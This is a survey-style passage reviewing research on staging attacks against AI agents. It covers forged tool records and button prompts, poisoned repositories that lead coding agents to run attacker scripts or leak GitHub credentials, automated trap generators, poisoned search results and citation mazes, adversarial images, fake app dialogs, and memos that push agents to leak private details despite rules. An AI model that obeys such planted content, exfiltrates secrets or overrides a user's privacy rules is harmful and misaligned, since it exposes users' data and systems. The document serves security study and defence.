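Accounts differ on how Claude in Chrome asks for the user's approval. Choi and colleagues show a prompt saying that Claude wants to click on the site, without naming the button or giving a reason. FPT IS describes a plan that the user approves at the start, after which the agent acts without asking again. The agent writes this plan before the model has read the page, so the plan can list only the harmless steps the user expects. Different versions or settings of the product may explain the difference, but the user doesn't learn in either case that the agent is about to buy something.

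At least the click prompt could have been more informative. The agent's map already linked the number to the real "Buy Now" button, so the software could have shown the user that label without relying on the model. A prompt can expose a model's misreading if it uses records the model has not interpreted. Choi and colleagues judged from the wording that users would probably be fooled, which is reasonable, but they did not measure how many users would approve the prompts.

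### How often models misread forged records

To measure the misreading on its own, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark of 157 cases. Each gives a model the output of a tool and asks a question about it, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events are in a calendar. In 112 cases the output is in JSON and contains calendar entries, files, emails, paper reviews, or comments and tickets from GitHub. The other 45 use simplified web pages like those in the click attack. An attack succeeds if the model's answer contains the attacker's data. The table gives the success rates with no added defence:

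| Model | JSON records | Web-page records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The models read these formats fairly well when nobody was attacking, answering 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web-page questions correctly.

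When forged JSON formed a whole record, 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% when it contained only loose fields that did not fit together. Wrong punctuation made little difference with GPT-5.2, so a record's overall shape seems to matter more than its exact characters, at least in JSON.

Real page-reading tools do not escape separators, so the web-page attacks in the table used genuine ones. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with the others. With imitation separators, the success rate against GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. The researchers did not compare complete and incomplete fakes on web pages.

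The table in FPT IS supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that switching to a stronger model does not help. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did better than the smaller models from the same companies, especially on web pages, but forgeries still fooled them about a third of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 mini.

These differences may rest on few attacks. The JSON rates in the table are all multiples of 1/67 and the web-page rates are all multiples of 1/15, which would fit 67 and 15 attacks per model. If so, the gap between 33.3% and 60.0% on web pages is only four attacks. The researchers also made up the web pages and paper reviews, although the other records came from real Google and GitHub services.

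The benchmark tests whether a model answers a question wrongly, but an agent that misreads a record will not always go on to do something harmful. Choi and colleagues tested complete agents separately, in their study of defences. The product demonstrations show that the attacks can lead to harmful actions, but the paper does not report how often they succeed.

### What the attacker has to know

All of these tests assume that the attacker knows how the agent lays out its data. That was easy to find out for some targets, since Nanobrowser's code is public and anyone who runs a coding agent can see how it receives ticket comments. The researchers reverse-engineered Claude in Chrome and Antigravity, which took more work but required no access to the companies' systems.

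The log of tool calls is harder to imitate because its format may exist only on the company's servers. The researchers had to jailbreak the models to get it, which Choi and colleagues say is not guaranteed to work. The forged code review and the forged emails in ChatGPT and Claude depend on this step. FPT IS reports that the method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with varying effort. It also says a company's larger and smaller models tend to share a format, so an attacker can target whichever is easier to jailbreak. Choi expects that attackers will still be able to extract the formats as models improve, because models cannot reliably withhold such details.

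The benchmark is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the format only roughly. The results for wrong punctuation suggest that small errors might not matter much in JSON. But incomplete records succeeded far less often, so an attacker who doesn't know which fields belong together would probably succeed less often than the headline rates.

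## How can a code repository be staged?

Repositories suit this attack because a coding agent infers what the developer wants from a project's setup notes, configuration files, tests, error messages and issue tickets. According to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), an attacker may only need to add a neutral sentence that presents an extra task as part of debugging, because the agent can mistake it for a real project requirement.

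The agent also acts on what it reads. Installing a package can run the package's code, and running a test runs the test's code, both with the developer's permissions. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) points out that developers who type such commands themselves have a moment to notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar address. Many agents run the commands without that pause.

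### An ordinary error and its documented fix

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 2026) shows how little an attacker needs to plant in a repository. The two researchers, from Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, had Claude Code get a freshly copied project running. The agent read the setup notes, installed the listed packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error because it had not been initialized. The error message included the initialization command, which was also in the setup notes, and the agent ran it.

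That command started a setup script, which fetched text from an internet record the attacker controlled and ran it. The attacker could then control the developer's computer remotely and read any passwords and keys that the developer's account had access to. The developer saw only two lines of output, which looked like a normal setup.

The agent was right that its user wanted a working project and that the program needed this setup step, but it wrongly assumed that the step would do nothing else. The notes and the error message were consistent, but the same stranger had written both, so their consistency was no evidence that the command was safe.

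A scan of the files could not have found the harmful command, because it was not in them. The script fetched the command only when it ran, and the attacker could replace the command at any time without changing the repository. The request would have looked like a routine lookup to anyone monitoring the network.

The script contained a line that runs whatever text comes back from outside, and a scanner or a careful reviewer could flag that line without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far when they conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack. They report no tests of scanners and no success rate for the attack. They recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything the scripts fetch.

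### A suggested fix that agents refused

Agents don't accept every fix they find in an error message. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine pairings of coding agent and model on Python projects with poisoned setup material. In one project, an error message recommended installing a package that appeared nowhere in the README or the list of required packages. No agent installed it in any of 90 runs. The agents' transcripts gave its absence from those files as one reason for suspicion. Another was that the project already contained the module that the package would supposedly provide. (Codex often loaded that module without triggering the error, so some of its runs are weak evidence of caution.)

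The same agents were much less careful with the project's own setup files. The table adds up the results for all nine pairings:

| What the attacker planted | Runs in which the agent caught it before installing |
|---|---|
| A package suggested only by an error message | 90 of 90 |
| An obviously misspelled package name | 268 of 270 |
| Build settings that redirect downloads | 30 of 90 |
| An untrusted download source in the requirements file | 25 of 90 |
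| A package version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 |

Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models were trained on many warnings about misspelled packages, whereas companies routinely use extra download sources for legitimate reasons. The models were often able to recognize the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package from an untrusted source in all 10 runs of one test. When the user then casually asked for a security review, it identified the package in all 10, but the package's code had already run.

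A simple program that checked package names, sources and versions before installation caught 10 of the 11 kinds of attack it was built for. It missed the one in which an error message recommended a package, because that package existed and had nothing visibly wrong with it. The agents had caught that attack by considering where the suggestion came from.

In the 0DIN demonstration, the setup notes supported the error message, which may be why Claude Code acted on it. But the two studies also differ in what the agent had to do, and running a project's own setup command is more ordinary than installing an unlisted package.

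### An issue disguised as a failed tool call

A third error message, this one entirely fake, appears in *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), RyotaK's study for the company GMO Flatt Security. RyotaK attacked a workflow that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub, for example to sort new issues. Agents in such workflows are attractive targets because, as *GitInject* (2026) notes, they hold a token with access to the repository, can post comments that every contributor sees, and can run commands.

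By default, only people with permission to change a repository were supposed to be able to trigger the workflow. But its permission check let through any GitHub app, an automated account that anyone can register, so an attacker could use an app to open an issue in someone else's public repository and have Claude Code read it.

RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like an error message from the tool that reads issues, with a false report that the read had failed and a suggestion for what to try instead. Claude Code took the error as real and followed the suggestion to recover from it. This could lead it to read secret credentials from its own environment and copy them into the public issue, where an attacker could get them and use them to change the repository's code. Anthropic's repository for the workflow had a similar weakness, so malicious code planted there could have spread to every project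 that used the workflow.

The issue combined a forged record with a command. As with the forged maintainer comments, the agent was wrong about who wrote the text, and it then treated a stranger's command as a way to finish its own task. The attack also depended on the faulty permission check and the agent's access to valuable credentials, neither of which is a failure of inference.

Anthropic fixed the check in January 2026, four days after RyotaK reported it. Later changes included removing secrets from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts and ignoring issues edited after the workflow begins. RyotaK had also found that Anthropic's example configuration let anyone trigger the workflow, and attackers exploited a similar configuration in another project that February. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) gives another example of a forged record on GitHub, a note made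 to look as if it came from an automated system for sorting issues.

### Poisoned repositories made to measure

Researchers wrote the traps above by hand. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) introduces TrojanForge, a program that automates the work. It starts with a real open-source project and a legitimate task, such as fixing a bug, and builds the attack around them in three stages.

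First, the target agent carries out the task on the clean project while TrojanForge records the agent's steps and works out which code they run. Malicious code placed there should run during normal work. TrojanForge then prompts a reviewer, which uses the same model as the target, to say where it would look for malicious code, and chooses the places the reviewer would check last. Finally, it tests several disguises on the target agent. If the agent detects all of them, TrojanForge turns the agent's reasons into requirements for the next round. It saves successful disguises for use on other projects.

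Yang and colleagues gave each of four agents up to 34 projects and tried to cause four kinds of harm in each project: stealing data, deleting files, changing security settings and installing a backdoor. TrojanForge found a working attack in 384 of 536 cases (72%). Backdoors succeeded in 96% of cases, while data theft and file deletion succeeded in a little over half.

These rates cannot be compared with single-attempt success rates, because TrojanForge could try up to 12 disguises per case and needed about five to eight on average. When the researchers made only one attempt per case, hiding data-stealing code at a random place, they succeeded against the agent Deepseek in 2.9% of cases, compared with 76.5% for the full method. An attacker who can test disguises on the same agent first therefore has a large advantage.

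The 384 successful repositories make up TrojanBench, which the researchers replayed on other agents and models. The last column below, calculated from the benchmark's counts, leaves out the repositories that TrojanForge had built against the agent in question:

| Agent and model | Attacks built for this agent | Attacks built for the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deepseek with V4-Flash | 75.0% | 48.9% |
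| OpenClaw with GLM-5.2 | 73.8% | 50.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Luna | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 64.7% | 29.1% |

Claude Code was much better than the other agents at resisting attacks made for a different agent, but its advantage was smaller against attacks made for it. Attacks that had worked on Claude Code also tended to work on the other three agents, where those that stole data succeeded 78.6% of the time on average.

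The model accounted for most of the difference between agents. Changing the model within the same agent software shifted the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while changing the software around the same model shifted it by at most 9.1 points. Newer models did better in some families but not all. About half as many attacks succeeded against GLM-5.3 as against GLM-5.2, whereas DeepSeek's V4-Pro was no safer than V4-Flash.

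Bagmar and Saraf found that the software around the model sometimes made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a package source on the user's own machine in all 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 caught an external source in none of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in all 10 in Copilot. Such opposite effects could partly cancel out in TrojanBench's averages. Yang and colleagues also ran all four agents with the same tool protocol, which may have made them more alike than they are in ordinary use.

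The case studies in *Trojan Horse* illustrate the disguises but don't show how often each kind works. In one, the harmful code sat deep in a chain of 1,000 nearly identical functions, and the agent ran the whole chain without inspecting the middle. In another, the harmful code was hundreds of lines away from the code the agent had to fix, among harmless functions with similar purposes. Both disguises rely on the agent not inspecting all the code, and neither has to change the agent's view of what the user wants.

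A third disguise used false evidence. TrojanForge presented data-stealing code as a routine health report, put it in a folder for security features and added a fake audit log. An agent that read the log could conclude that somebody had already checked the code. Other disguises used misleading comments, so an agent relying on them would misunderstand what a function did.

The main experiments tested the agents' own caution, without added defences. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies share records of successful attacks and rescan repositories their agents have already handled. They have withheld the attack generator and the poisoned repositories from the public.

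### The same trap under different requests

TrojanForge adapts the trap to the task. In *Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues instead studied how the user's choices affect an attack that is already in place. Their CIPR benchmark uses 20 real repositories and four tasks: installing and building the project, running its tests, fixing a bug, and adding a feature.

The researchers wrote each request in four styles: plain (the baseline), chatty and vague, very short, and full of typing errors. They gave the agent no standing instructions, ordinary productivity instructions, or those plus security rules. They tested each combination on every repository with two versions of the malicious code, one in a file the task would use and one in a separate script that the file started. This made 1,920 runs, all with Codex and GPT-5.4. They counted an attack as successful if a planted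 secret reached a mock server.

The agent leaked the secret in 45.5% of runs when the user asked it to run the tests, compared with 24.9% for installation, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Zhu and colleagues call this a 4.5-fold difference, although the highest rate is about 5.3 times the lowest.

In a closer comparison of the two riskiest tasks, the agent warned the user in only 8.2% of test runs, compared with 30.9% of installations. The attack often worked even when the agent had read the poisoned file before or during the task, succeeding in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installations.

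When Codex was asked to install the web library axios, it examined the configuration file, found a suspicious command and warned the user. But when asked to run the library's tests, it treated a poisoned helper file as part of the test setup, ran it, fixed unrelated problems and ran it again. The request to run tests seems to have led Codex to treat the file as something to execute rather than inspect.

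The attackers poisoned configuration files for installation and test files for testing, so the two tasks aren't perfectly comparable. But they also poisoned test files for bug fixing and feature work, where the attacks succeeded much less often. For those tasks, the agent had to choose what to read and change, and it was less likely to run the poisoned file.

Very short requests lowered the attack's success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%. Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations. In their main results, they suggest that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and came across the poisoned files, but in their abstract and case study, they argue that it did less work and stopped before reaching them. The second explanation fits their evidence better. In one repository, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands after a full request, but made only 37 calls and ran two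 test commands after a short one. Warnings also did not increase overall, although they should have if the agent had been finding more of the malicious code.

The effect of wording was modest and barely statistically significant. It may also be exaggerated, because the researchers picked these three styles from 15 after they stood out in a preliminary experiment. Requests with typing errors succeeded slightly more often than the baseline, but this could be due to chance.

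Vague requests are not a good defence, because they helped mainly by causing agents to leave work undone. CIPR also doesn't test attackers who use false clues to determine how an agent interprets a vague request. Such attackers could have more influence when the request is short.

Security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce theft, often because the warning came after the code had run. Running tests also carried a high risk for GPT-5.5 and two other agents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best.

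### Comments, issues and the layout of files

Several studies have compared places where an attacker can put an explicit command. *RepoGuardBench* tested READMEs, issues, code comments, test logs and rule files (standing instructions for agents), and found comments and rule files the riskiest. Most of its tests used Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of small models from 2024, so its rates are now mainly of historical interest. Larger models in that family attempted more of the planted actions, from none at the smallest size to 83% at the largest.

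Issues are also risky in current products. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) put malicious instructions into issues, including in comments and attached PDFs. They tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard. Almost all the refusals came from the models rather than the software around them, which agrees with the TrojanBench averages. *CodeIPI* similarly tests bug-fixing agents with commands in issues, comments and READMEs.

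The arrangement of a project also matters. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) planted a command to run a script in 100 open-source projects, then asked an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to explain each project. They measured separately whether the agent opened the file containing the command and whether it then obeyed.

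With the command at the top of the README, the attack succeeded in 44.0% of runs on the simplest projects and 26.5% on the most complex, where the code was split into many connected parts. The agent opened the README about as often in both groups, so the difference came mainly from how often it obeyed the command. When Day and colleagues moved the command into source code, success fell from 38% at the second level of folders to 8.5% at the fourth, because the agent opened deeply buried files less often.

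A plain command worked better at the start of the README than at the end, apparently because by the end the agent had read enough to treat the text as documentation. A command formatted to look like a message from the system worked best at the end of the file. These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. On the same 10 projects, a command at the top of the README succeeded in about a quarter of runs in one experiment and in fewer than one in 10 in another.

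Day and colleagues also tried giving the agent a reason to be suspicious. A rule file that prohibited running scripts from the repository cut the attack's success rate from 25.7% to 10.2%. Starting the project folder's name with "prompt_injection_testing" made no clear difference. In the few runs where the model mentioned prompt injection, it took the name as a description of the project's purpose, a reasonable inference that did not help it resist the attack.

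False evidence can also accompany code that an agent is asked to review. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) has agents review proposed changes that reintroduce a security flaw the project had fixed. Each proposal comes with one of 15 misleading descriptions, such as a claim that someone has already approved it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70% or more of the proposals under every description. Weaker agents rejected fewer than 40% when the description claimed prior approval, a bug fix or a need for compatibility with other packages. The agents could check each description against the code, which an agent setting up an unfamiliar project may not be able to do.

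### Which parts of a repository agents trust most

Agents probably trust rule files most, because agent software often loads these files as instructions before the work begins. Day and colleagues found that planted commands were most effective there. Agents also put a good deal of trust in a project's build and test files. They missed altered download settings in about two thirds of Bagmar and Saraf's runs, and they ran poisoned tests with few warnings in CIPR. They were most suspicious of misspelled package names and of an error message that nothing else in the project supported. This ranking is tentative because no study has tried the same attack in all these places with the same models.

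The studies also planted different kinds of material:

| Planted material | Studies |
|---|---|
| Explicit commands | Day and colleagues; *RepoGuardBench*; Singh and colleagues |
| A forged tool error containing a command | RyotaK |
| Misleading setup material or false claims | Hall and Engelbrecht; Bagmar and Saraf; *SEVRA-BENCH* |
| Malicious code that runs during normal work | Zhu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues, sometimes with false evidence added |

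The large CIPR and TrojanBench experiments therefore provide more evidence about whether agents notice harmful code than about whether false clues mislead them. Most of the evidence on false clues comes from the 0DIN demonstration, the setup tests and *SEVRA-BENCH*.

One direct comparison suggests that avoiding explicit commands can help an attacker. Bagmar and Saraf cite Qu and colleagues' 2026 study of the add-on skills that coding agents use. Under strong defences, explicit instructions never succeeded, but the same harmful code got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases when it was placed in documentation for the agent to reuse.

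## How can web pages, apps and search results be staged?

Outside a repository, an agent reads the work of many more people. One search can return pages by ten authors, and one shopping page can combine the shop's buttons with sellers' descriptions and customers' reviews. An attacker usually controls only a small part of this material, so the attack's success depends largely on which part it is and whether the agent checks it against the rest.

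### False passages in search results

Zhan and colleagues found that false passages misled models more when written in a neutral style than in an authoritative one. They ran their tests with a program called POTEMKIN, which sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent searches, POTEMKIN replaces some of the results with false ones and returns the altered set in the usual format. It works from saved copies of the real results, so changes on the live web cannot affect the comparison. The main study consisted of more than 11,000 runs on five models from 2024.

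In the first set of tests, agents judged claims from a fact-checking dataset after retrieving ten passages about each. The share of wrong verdicts was 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five, excluding runs in which the agent declined to decide. The average levelled off between three and five false passages, but individual models varied. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose from 50.7% to 66.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 43.3% to 36.2%.

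Attackers may also be able to discredit true statements by making them sound tentative. Zhan and colleagues gave agents pairs of claims that differed only in how confident the wording was. Agents rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were worded cautiously and 6.8% when they were worded confidently, but accepted false claims about equally often either way. However, the effect comes entirely from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their rates are consistent with a test of 15 true claims per model. If so, each of the two rejected only three more true claims in the cautious wording than in the confident one.

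POTEMKIN's agents had no other source to check the results against, which made the attack easier. Research agents in ordinary use search repeatedly and compare what they find. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two experiments with such agents. In SafeSearch, researchers added one unreliable website to real search results in 300 test cases, and the attack succeeded up to 90.5% of the time, depending on the agent. False claims that were hard to verify did the most harm. Breadcrumbing found that cross-checking often weakens the effect of a single planted page. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add one entry to the results of every query and make the entries support one another. Cross-checking can therefore help the attacker if the agent counts pages without considering who wrote them.

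An attacker may need to alter only one page if agents keep returning to it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that on many common topics, including finance, medicine and product recommendations, research agents consistently relied on the same user-written pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. By adding a short text to one such page, an attacker could make agents cite it and promote whatever the attacker chose in answers to many different questions. The attacker did not need to know how users would phrase their questions or what the agents would search for.

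*Security of Deep Research Agents* points out that websites can often recognize a request from a research agent. An attacker's site can therefore send the agent a false page and show human visitors a clean one, so a user who checks the agent's citations may find nothing wrong.

An attacker can stage these surroundings without planting a command. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests agents by adding only misleading but credible-looking sources, with no instructions, to the material they can retrieve. A benchmark in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) keeps the question and a false claim about an invented brand fixed, and varies how well the web pages support the claim. The pages first only assert the claim, then blend it into relevant context, and finally add apparent corroboration. The benchmark also records whether an agent that has adopted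 the claim later checks it and recovers.

Planted evidence can be accurate, in which case checking whether it is true would not catch the attack. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), the attacker supplies accurate evidence about a question close to the one the user asked, and the agent takes its answer from that evidence without checking that the details match. For instance, an agent asked about this year's version of a product might use a correct page about last year's.

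### Mazes of invented papers

In the maze tests, agents had to review the research on a topic by looking up papers and following their references. They searched a real citation network of 9,878 papers, to which POTEMKIN had added a circle of invented ones. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 entered the circle in about 95% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama 3 did so in only 5.6%, but it followed references in only eight runs and entered the circle in seven of them.

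Fewer than 1% of runs in Zhan and colleagues' tests went round the circle of invented papers repeatedly, although they describe the result as infinite loops. Agents could make at most ten tool calls per task. In about 31% of runs, the agent went round once and stopped, and in 27% it used the invented papers without going round at all. Agents that entered a circle spent, on average, two of about four look-ups there. Invented sources in the final answer may do more harm than the wasted steps. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both recommended a non-existent survey of a well-known training method without mentioning anything odd about it.

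Zhan and colleagues argue that an agent's resistance to false passages and its resistance to mazes don't predict each other, because false passages exploit what the agent believes and mazes exploit its habit of following references. To test this, they trained a simple statistical model to predict from the features of a run whether one attack would succeed, then applied it to the other attack. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best predictor was wording for false passages and the agent's pattern of tool calls for mazes.

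They also repeated both attacks on five newer models, with about 100 tasks per model for each attack:

| Model | Wrong verdicts with five false passages in ten | Runs that entered a maze | Share of steps wasted there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

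Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the false passages best but still entered more than half of the mazes, so a developer who tested only for false passages could miss a model's weakness to mazes. But the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest mazes, and five models are too few to show that the two weaknesses are unrelated. The newer models averaged 42.5% wrong verdicts, compared with 58.4% for the 2024 models. They entered mazes about as often (excluding Llama 3) but wasted fewer steps in them.

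### An uploaded picture

Many agents operate websites and phone apps through the screen. They receive a screenshot or a text description of the screen and reply with an action such as a tap. In the attack with forged button numbers, the agent pressed a different button from the one it intended. An attacker can also change the surroundings so that the agent intends to press the wrong button, because it seems to be the right next step.

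Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, assume the attacker is an ordinary user who can upload one picture, such as a product photo. They altered the picture's pixels so that an agent viewing the page would open a web address of the attacker's choice. Earlier attacks of this kind kept the picture in roughly the same place with similar surroundings, but real shops and social networks constantly rearrange their pages. When the surroundings changed, two earlier methods averaged only 3.9% to 11.1% success.

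Zhang and colleagues had a language model make templates of six real websites, including Amazon and the Chinese social network RedNote. They filled the templates with varying products or posts and adjusted an attack picture until it worked across many arrangements. The procedure also favoured changes that drew the target model's attention to the picture and away from the rest of the page. On 1,200 simulated pages per site, the attack's average success rate ranged from 16.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 50.1% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. They tested only four models, all of them small, older and open.

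The attacker needs access to the model's internal workings to calculate the changes. Pictures made for one model sometimes worked on closely related models, with success rates of 14.1% and 19.2% in two examples. But pictures made for LLaVA never worked on the other three models, and pictures made for those models never worked on LLaVA.

The picture may also be easier to notice than the researchers suggest. They limit the change to 32 of 255 brightness levels per pixel so that users will not see it. But they object to adding random noise to uploads as a defence because, they say, a change of only eight levels visibly damages the image.

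This attack is more like a hidden command than false evidence, because nothing in the picture gives the agent a reason to open the address. In a demonstration on a copy of a music site, an agent was asked to open the first recommended playlist but went straight to a promotional page instead.

### A changed order and a false dialog

Phone apps provide clearer examples of attacks that change the apparent purpose of a step. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to order one set of temporary tattoos and to stop at the payment page for confirmation. A promotional message in the product description leads the agent to change the quantity to two. The user had stated the quantity, so the agent did not need to infer it, but it still let a seller's message affect how it carried out the order. Because the agent stops at the payment page, the user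 can catch the mistake if they check the quantity.

A false dialog box can make an extra action look like part of the job. For example, an agent forwarding a contract to a legal department sees a dialog requiring it to first send the contract's tracking code to an account for verification. The agent sends the code to the account, which belongs to the attacker, and then finishes the task, so the user may not notice the leak.

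MobileProbe, the program behind these cases, fits each attack to the agent. It first records how the agent carries out a task without an attack. It then looks for a page where an outsider's content could plausibly appear and where the agent is about to make an important decision. It writes several messages for that page, tries them on the agent and revises them based on how the agent reacts, with up to 15 trials per attack.

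The researchers built 83 attacks across 12 apps. In 44 of them, the attacker only publishes text, such as an email, a post or a product description. In the other 39, the user has installed an unofficial version of an app that displays a false dialog. Either way, the attack does not change once it is built and needs no further access to the agent, but its designer has already watched the agent do that same task.

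| Agent | Planted text | False dialogs | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.8% | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model to locate buttons | 78.0% | 95.7% | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5, a small model that can run on a phone | 78.8% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

As with TrojanForge's poisoned repositories, much of this success comes from testing the attack beforehand and revising it. When a language model wrote one message without any trials, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.0% of cases. MobileProbe without its revision stage succeeded in 28.5%. An attacker who cannot practise on the same agent and task would probably get results closer to these.

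The definition of success also differs between the columns. A false dialog counts as successful when the agent presses its accept button, even if nothing harmful follows. For planted text, Jin and colleagues check whether the app reached the state the attacker wanted, and a language model also judges cases where the agent tried to comply but lacked the skill. The results combine messages that make false claims with others that issue urgent requests or impersonate an authority, so the figures do not show how well false evidence works by itself.

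Attacks succeeded more often when they did not conflict with the user's request. Those that added an extra action, such as leaking data or changing a record, succeeded in 85.2% to 91.7% of cases, compared with 75.0% to 81.0% for those meant to spoil the task. When an attack that added an action succeeded, Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed the original task 68.1% of the time and GUI-Owl 46.4%, counting only tasks each could do normally. A more capable agent may therefore hide an attack better, because it is more likely to finish what the user asked for.

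A test that puts each attack in one fixed place could record an agent as safe when it never encountered the attack. In MobileProbe, when a human expert chose the fixed place, agents never reached it in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. Choosing the place from each agent's own route cut that to between 3.6% and 6.0%.

### An app that claims not to be ready

*When Agents See Differently* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a whole app but doesn't know what its users will ask. The attacker publishes an app, or a modified copy of one, containing fixed messages and a decoy button. The attack succeeds if the agent presses the decoy.

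The attacker wants the messages to reach the agent without alerting the user. Some agents read the text labels that apps provide for screen readers, so the attacker can insert tiny controls and relabel the real ones, for example by marking a working record button as locked. For agents that use screenshots, the attacker writes the message in a colour almost identical to the background and places it behind the phone's front camera, which partly hides it from the user but doesn't remove it from the screenshot.

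Li and colleagues compared nine strategies using their standard wording. False claims about the state of the app worked best, with an average success rate of 42.3%. Offers of a shortcut succeeded in 21.4% of cases, and attempts to make the decoy look safer, more popular or more prominent succeeded in 11.7%. Combining a false claim about the app's state with an offer of a shortcut raised the rate to 69.3%. In a cloud-storage app, for example, an attacker could display a message that sharing is locked until the user verifies the account, and direct the agent to the decoy. As in the repository that had to be initialized first, the agent is still trying to do what its user asked, but mistakes the attacker's step for a necessary one.

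The full attack also adapts the wording to each app. The researchers tested it on 546 tasks in 13 apps, with five agent programs and three models, and kept the test requests separate from those used to tune the messages. When they altered the agent's input directly, the agent chose the decoy as its first action in 77.4% of cases. In working apps, it pressed the decoy within five steps in 67.2% of cases. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and two newer but lightweight models, Qwen3.5-Flash and Gemma 4 E4B. These averages may therefore not apply to the strongest current models.

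More reasoning made the attack more successful in the one combination that Li and colleagues tested, the AutoDroid agent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In working apps, on tasks that the apps supported, the attack's success rate rose from 43.3% at the lowest reasoning setting to 79.1% at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons for longer keeps returning to the false message as relevant evidence. In that case, more reasoning would help only if the agent used it to question where the message came from.

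None of the 195 participants noticed the faint text unprompted. Of these, 186 examined screenshots and nine used an app. Even after the researchers told participants where to look, 37.1% of those with screenshots could not see the text.

The study used a harmless decoy, so it shows that an app can misdirect an agent but did not measure how much damage would follow. An attacker who controls an app can already do a lot through its code, so the agent adds the most danger when it has something the app could not otherwise get, such as information from the user's email or permission to act in another app.

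### Private details that seem to be required

An agent can also reveal private information because a form appears to need it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the routine job of drafting background material for a product offer. The context included an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which the agent was allowed to read but not share. The agent had to fill in a form with fields for these details, and according to a memo, a compliance review required them.

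The researchers tested every combination of six levels of pressure and four levels of privacy rule once on each of five models. In 60 of the 120 runs, the agent put at least one forbidden detail in the form, and these forms contained an average of 3.25 of the four details. The share of runs with a forbidden detail ranged from 20.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku's low rate may partly reflect formatting errors, since only 14 of its 24 answers contained a readable form.

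| Privacy rule in the prompt | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 |
| The same ban, with priority over any memo | 8 of 30 |

The first row is weak evidence about the attack, because nobody had told the agent that the details were off limits. The other rows are more worrying. Under the strictest rule, the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 runs, while the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing.

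It is less clear how much the memo contributed. The lowest level of pressure had no memo, only empty fields, and the highest included a plain command to fill in the fields even if another instruction forbade it. Dong and colleagues do not give separate results for each level, so the form itself may have prompted some of the leaks. The memo was part of a single prompt, not a page the agent found on the web. The researchers captured the completed forms without sending them anywhere.

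If a real agent made this mistake, its user might not find out. The task and the choice of tool would both be correct, and many products show only a summary of what the agent has sent. The two DeepSeek models leaked details in 26 runs, and the researchers' keyword search of those runs found no mention of making an exception to the rule.

### How much the attacker must control

The studies assume very different attackers:

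| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* | A short text on one popular page | Knowledge of which pages agents often retrieve |
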